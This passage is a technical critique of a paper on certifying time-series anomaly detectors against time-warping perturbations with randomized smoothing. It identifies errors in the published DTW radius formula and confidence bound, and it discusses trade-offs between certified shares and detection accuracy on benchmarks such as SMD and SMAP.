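Such a series can change a detector's decision. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the readings, with alternating weights of +1/√50 and −1/√50, and the threshold is 0.5 above the original score. Smoothing certifies exactly r = 0.5. The altered series raises the median score by 0.509 and sets off the alarm, although the printed theorem rules this out. The paper's formula for other norms gives an even larger radius for the same series, and the triangle inequality again reduces it to r − R.

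### How to read the published DTW radii

The printed radius exceeds r − R by a factor of at most R/M, which can't be more than √50 ≈ 7.1 for the 50-step windows in the experiments. For the COUTA detector on SMAP, a set of spacecraft and soil-moisture measurements, the published average radius is 0.037. Correcting the formula would put it between 0.005 and 0.037, depending on the envelope of every window. The error doesn't affect the share of windows with a radius above zero, since both formulas are positive whenever r exceeds R.

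A second discrepancy is that some published radii exceed the limit set by the sampling. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, r can't exceed 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5, and a DTW radius from the lemma can't exceed r. The largest published radii for the DeepSVDDTS detector are 2.318 on SMD and 2.347 on MSL. The printed formula for the confidence bound may explain this, because it sums one binomial term too many, so almost any percentile passes when all 1,000 scores fall on the same side of the threshold. If the code follows the printed formula, some shares of certified windows are also too high.

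Even with both errors corrected, the certificate covers time warps only where they are also small pointwise changes. The ℓ2 ball has to contain every warp that has a DTW distance of zero from the input. Consider a window that is flat except for a one-step spike of height 1 in the middle, with the paper's default band of four steps. The spike and the four readings on either side can each change by 1, so R = √9 = 3. At σ = 0.5, r can't exceed 1.23, and the certificate is zero. To reach r = 3 with 1,000 copies, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.22, more than the height of the spike. R is only slightly smaller for a smooth signal such as a sine wave of height 1 that repeats every 50 steps, at about 2.8.

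In the published results on SMD, widening the band from 2 to 10 steps reduced the share of certified windows from 83% to 71%. With the 10-step band, lengthening the windows from 50 to 200 steps reduced the share to 33%. More noise gives larger radii but eventually weakens detection. On UCR-1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2.0 increased the average published radius from 0.177 to 0.541 but lowered the F1 score from 0.949 to 0.821.

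A detector can be certified on most windows and still perform poorly. On credit-card transactions, COUTA had a certified radius above zero for 99.86% of windows, but smoothing reduced its F1 score from 0.192 to 0.003. A detector that almost never raises an alarm is easy to certify, and only 0.17% of the transactions are anomalous.

Liu and colleagues leave classification for future work, but their lemma requires only an ℓ2 radius. The corrected formula r − R would therefore also apply to smoothed classifiers such as those of Dong and colleagues. Certifying larger shifts of sharp features would probably require adding noise to the timing itself, much as Wasserstein smoothing adds noise to the flows between time steps.
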